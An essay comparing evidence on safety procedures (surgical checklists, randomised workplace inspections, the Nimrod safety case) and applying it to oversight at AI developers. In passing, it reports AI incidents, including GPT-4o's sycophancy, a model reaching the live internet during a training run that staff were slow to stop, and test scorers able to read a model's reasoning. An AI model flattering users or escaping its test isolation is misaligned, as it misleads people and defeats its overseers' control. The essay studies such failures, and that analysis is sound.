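The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is probably the best-studied safety procedure. The operating team goes through its 19 items aloud in three stages, before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and later confirms that it has counted all the sponges.

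In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so other changes over the same months could explain part of the fall. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew their hospital was in a study, although the improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the room.

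A much larger study found almost no effect. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and hospitals across the province adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both differences could be due to chance. The data are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with the fall of nearly half at the eight hospitals.

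### Why the two studies disagree

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) is a debate about the difference between researchers from both studies. Haynes and his colleague Atul Gawande point out that most of Ontario's patients were outpatients having fairly safe procedures, such as eye surgery, so there were few deaths to prevent. But this explains little of the gap. Ontario's inpatients started with a slightly higher risk of death than patients in the eight hospitals, and their death rate fell by only about 8%, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

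The way hospitals introduced the checklist is a better explanation. At each of the eight hospitals, a local investigator led the project with the management's support. The researchers told the investigator where the hospital's care was weak, helped to train the staff and visited in person. Each hospital adapted the checklist to its own routine and started with one to four operating rooms. Ontario required public reporting but no formal team training, though 97 of its 101 hospitals used some special intervention or educational programme.

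Scotland also gave its hospitals careful support, and surgical deaths there fell by 39% according to Haynes and Gawande, or 36.6% according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and the other parts may have contributed to the fall.

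In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but not at the others. Urbach and Dimick object that there was no effect across the state as a whole, and that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande largely accept this, but reply that motivated teams still need a good tool. The only randomised trial published by the time of the debate, conducted in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths.

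The checklist probably helps when a hospital introduces it well, but by less than the first study suggested. Ontario's result alone doesn't show whether the checklist has little effect or teams didn't use it properly. If proper use cut deaths by 47%, the fall seen at the eight hospitals, and Ontario's teams used the checklist properly in 18% of operations, deaths would have fallen by about 8%. A checklist that cut deaths by only 8% would have produced the same result if every team had used it properly.

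### When the form replaces the check

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Later research shows that such a figure can be weak evidence of proper use, so poor use may still be the explanation.

Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) observed 51 operations at a large teaching hospital for *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*. Nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the team had done the steps. Teams rarely held the final discussion, yet nurses had always ticked the boxes for it on the forms they showed the researchers. Nurses could answer "no", but most did not see this as a real option, and an empty box could lead to an error report weeks later. The compliance figure, which nobody audited, also affected the hospital's funding. The nurses knew that filling in the form early broke their professional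 standards, but the hospital had made this easier than recording accurately what the team did.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared medical records with video recordings of 45 operations in a Danish operating room. According to the records, teams had completed 89% of the checklist's items, but on the recordings they completed 47%. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. But much of the checklist's purpose is to have staff say the items aloud, so that a colleague can notice a mistake. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, discuss a similar gap in a Belgian surgical team.

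This is *ritual compliance*, in which people complete the record of a safeguard without doing what the safeguard is for. Kroll and colleagues describe it as risk management performed for its own sake. They count some auditing and documentation of AI models among the rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

An AI developer could easily make the Ontario hospital's mistake. Suppose its release form asks "Is the test environment offline?" and the software will not accept "no". A busy engineer will tick "yes" after reading the design document. If the form instead asks her to attach the error message from a failed attempt to open an outside web page, she can't complete it honestly without trying. The form should also accept "not done", and her manager should treat that answer as useful information.

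### Inspections chosen at random

California's workplace-safety inspections provide stronger evidence because the state chose which workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected workplaces were simply better managed, a problem that affects the South Carolina result.

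In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment or wages.

Both groups had to obey the same safety laws, so the study measures what an inspection adds to a rule that already applies. This is more useful to AI developers than a measure of the rule's own effect, because they already have plenty of written policies. The 9% fall is modest, but it came from ordinary inspections by a public agency, without the intensive support that the eight hospitals received.

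Inspections might not have as large an effect in AI. An inspector can see within minutes that a saw has no guard, but needs access and expertise to discover that a scorer can read a model's reasoning. Inspections would probably work best where an outsider can test the safeguard directly, for example by checking that a machine is offline or that a stop mechanism works.

### The Nimrod safety case

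An independent check can also become a formality. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot pipe, a danger present in the design for decades.

The aircraft had a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the chatbot company, the main claim might be that the chatbot is safe enough to launch in a second country. One smaller claim would be that staff can read the flagged requests, and the evidence would be the forecast number of requests and the number of reviewers. A critic can then challenge a particular step, such as the forecast, instead of arguing about whether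 the chatbot is safe overall.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, drew up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry, and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported signing off the work without reading the reports properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

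In The Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave traced the failure of the aircraft's safety case to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork to finish rather than a search for danger. He recommended calling such documents "risk cases" and keeping them short and easy to understand. The new name would remind authors to look for risks, but a company could fill in a risk case just as mechanically.

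Safety cases are still worth writing because they can show when an argument no longer holds, as OpenAI's did when its model reached the live internet in September 2026. But OpenAI could have tested the assumption that the model couldn't reach the internet before the incident. For each claim in a safety case, a company should state what observation would prove it wrong and who will look for it.

### Whether AI developers keep their promises

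Researchers have studied what AI developers promise much more than whether they keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using detailed criteria and information the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

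These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company would score zero if it guarded its weights well but said nothing about it, and could score highly by describing an excellent procedure that its staff ignore. Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index have much the same problem, because graders depend largely on published documents and companies' own answers. The Danish researchers found their gap only because they could compare the records with recordings, and outsiders rarely have similar evidence about an AI company.

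Incidents sometimes provide that comparison. A scorecard based on published policies would have given OpenAI credit for its 30-minute rule, which staff did not follow in the September run. But incidents are a biased sample because they seldom reveal the occasions when people followed a rule.

Audits of the organisation, as distinct from tests of its models, could fill this gap. They would examine, for example, who receives a warning and what they do with it. Such audits are still uncommon in AI.

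No published study has linked certification, or compliance with a safety framework, to fewer AI incidents. Individual cases, such as the exposure of Claude's reasoning, cannot show whether either one reduces incidents. Anthropic was certified, but it also looked for such errors and published them, so its record would appear worse than that of a company that never looked.

### Why AI risk assessments fail

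A company may carry out all the required risk assessments and still learn little from them. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) attributes this to the usual method, in which a team scores how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, often from 1 to 5. People tend to be too optimistic and to stay close to the first number they hear. The team may also have a reason to score low, since a high score could delay its own product. Few teams understand both AI and risk management, and the executives who make the decision often cannot judge the scores they receive.

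Murphy and Matthews propose replacing some of this guesswork with 64 observable factors, such as how many people a system affects, how sensitive its data is and how often it has had security incidents. A manager can check an answer of "two million users" more easily than a likelihood rating of "3".

Their suggested formula still depends heavily on judgement. It multiplies likelihood by impact, then by one minus a fifth of the score for how well the safeguards work. Suppose a team rates likelihood at 4 and impact at 5. If it gives its safeguards a 3, the risk score is 8 (4 × 5 × 0.4). A 4 halves the risk score to 4, and a 5 reduces it to zero, however dangerous the system is. The chatbot company's safety lead, who believed that staff read every flagged request, might honestly have chosen 5. A better rule would allow a high safeguard score only after someone independent had tried to defeat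 the safeguards.

Murphy and Matthews base their argument on earlier research on judgement and a few well-known failures. They did not test the method, and they say somebody still has to test whether it reduces incidents.

### Following every process, or not following it

Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still fail, as NASA did with its waivers. If they are right, adding rules will help little. They suggest that before each release, a team should write down a plausible chain of decisions leading to a disaster.

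Many AI safety researchers think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Ziosi and colleagues treat such failures as a separate class of problem, in which experts agree on a practice but organisations apply it badly. On this view, the remedy is to follow established practices reliably.

The documented cases support both claims.

| Case | Was there a suitable procedure? | Did people follow it? |
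|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No. The release tests did not measure sycophancy | They appear to have followed the procedure they had |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Yes, a review of every change | No. Somebody bypassed it |
| Irregular's open connection, 2026 | Yes, isolation from the internet | No. Staff did not set it up as intended |
| Hugging Face, alert of 27 June 2026 | Apparently no clear rule for stopping a test | Staff investigated and let it run |
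| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | Yes, a pause within 30 minutes | No. Stopping took about two and a half hours |

The GPT-4o case fits Barkett and colleagues' claim best. Irregular's tests and the September run fit the other claim. Three Mile Island, one of Barkett and colleagues' historical cases, supports both, because the operators had come to rely on informal workarounds that differed from the plant's written procedures.

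The two claims are compatible because a procedure prevents a failure only if it covers that failure and people carry it out properly. Suppose a company's procedures cover 60% of the serious failures it might have, and staff carry them out properly 47% of the time, which is the share of items the Danish teams completed. The company prevents about 28% of those failures (0.60 × 0.47). If it raises proper use to 90%, it prevents 54%. If it instead expands coverage to 90% but proper use stays at 47%, it prevents only 42%.

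A second company might follow its procedures 95% of the time, but those procedures might cover only 30% of serious failures. This company would also prevent about 28% of serious failures. Following the procedures perfectly would raise this to only 30%, while doubling their coverage would raise it to 57%.

A company with limited time should therefore find out which problem it has. Checking whether people follow the procedures is usually quicker. The company can compare 20 randomly chosen recent safety records with the server logs, which might take a day or two. If several records are false, it should fix that before writing new procedures. If all are accurate, it would do better to look for what the procedures fail to cover, for example by having a team imagine the next disaster. In either case, it should test its two or three most critical safeguards directly, because being wrong about them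 would do so much harm.

### What a convincing test would compare

Comparing certified and uncertified AI companies would be easy, but the results would be hard to interpret. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look more effective than it is. They may also look harder for incidents and report more of them, which would have the opposite effect.

A developer could run a much better test on its own training and test environments by randomly assigning each new environment to one of three groups. Staff would set up the first group as usual. For the second, they would also fill in a written checklist. For the third, they would use the same checklist after training, and an inspector would test some of their environments without warning. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the checklist alone, and comparing the last two would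 show what training and inspection add. The surgical studies could not clearly separate these effects.

An independent team would then examine every environment in the same way, without knowing which group it was in, and count the serious faults. It should look for open internet connections, scorers that can read a model's reasoning and stop mechanisms that do not work. The team should also compare the checklists with the logs to see how often staff had done what they recorded, and measure how much time each method took.

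Counting faults is a much more practical way to test a procedure than counting harmful runs. Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006. Researchers would need more than a million runs in each group to reliably detect a halving of that rate, and even more because one misconfiguration can affect many runs. When Anthropic re-certified its training environments, staff flagged over 10% of them for various faults. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take only about 430 environments in each group.

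A regulator should also run a second, slower test across companies to check whether fewer faults mean fewer people harmed. There are too few leading developers for this test, but it could cover the thousands of organisations that use AI for recruitment, credit and similar decisions. When the EU's duties for such systems begin in December 2027, authorities will not be able to inspect every organisation at once. They could choose the first few hundred at random, as California did, and compare them with organisations still waiting for an inspection. Researchers should measure harm that outsiders can count in the same way in both groups, such as wrongful rejections in a random sample of past decisions. If they relied on self-reported incidents, inspections that made organisations report more honestly would appear to have made them less safe.
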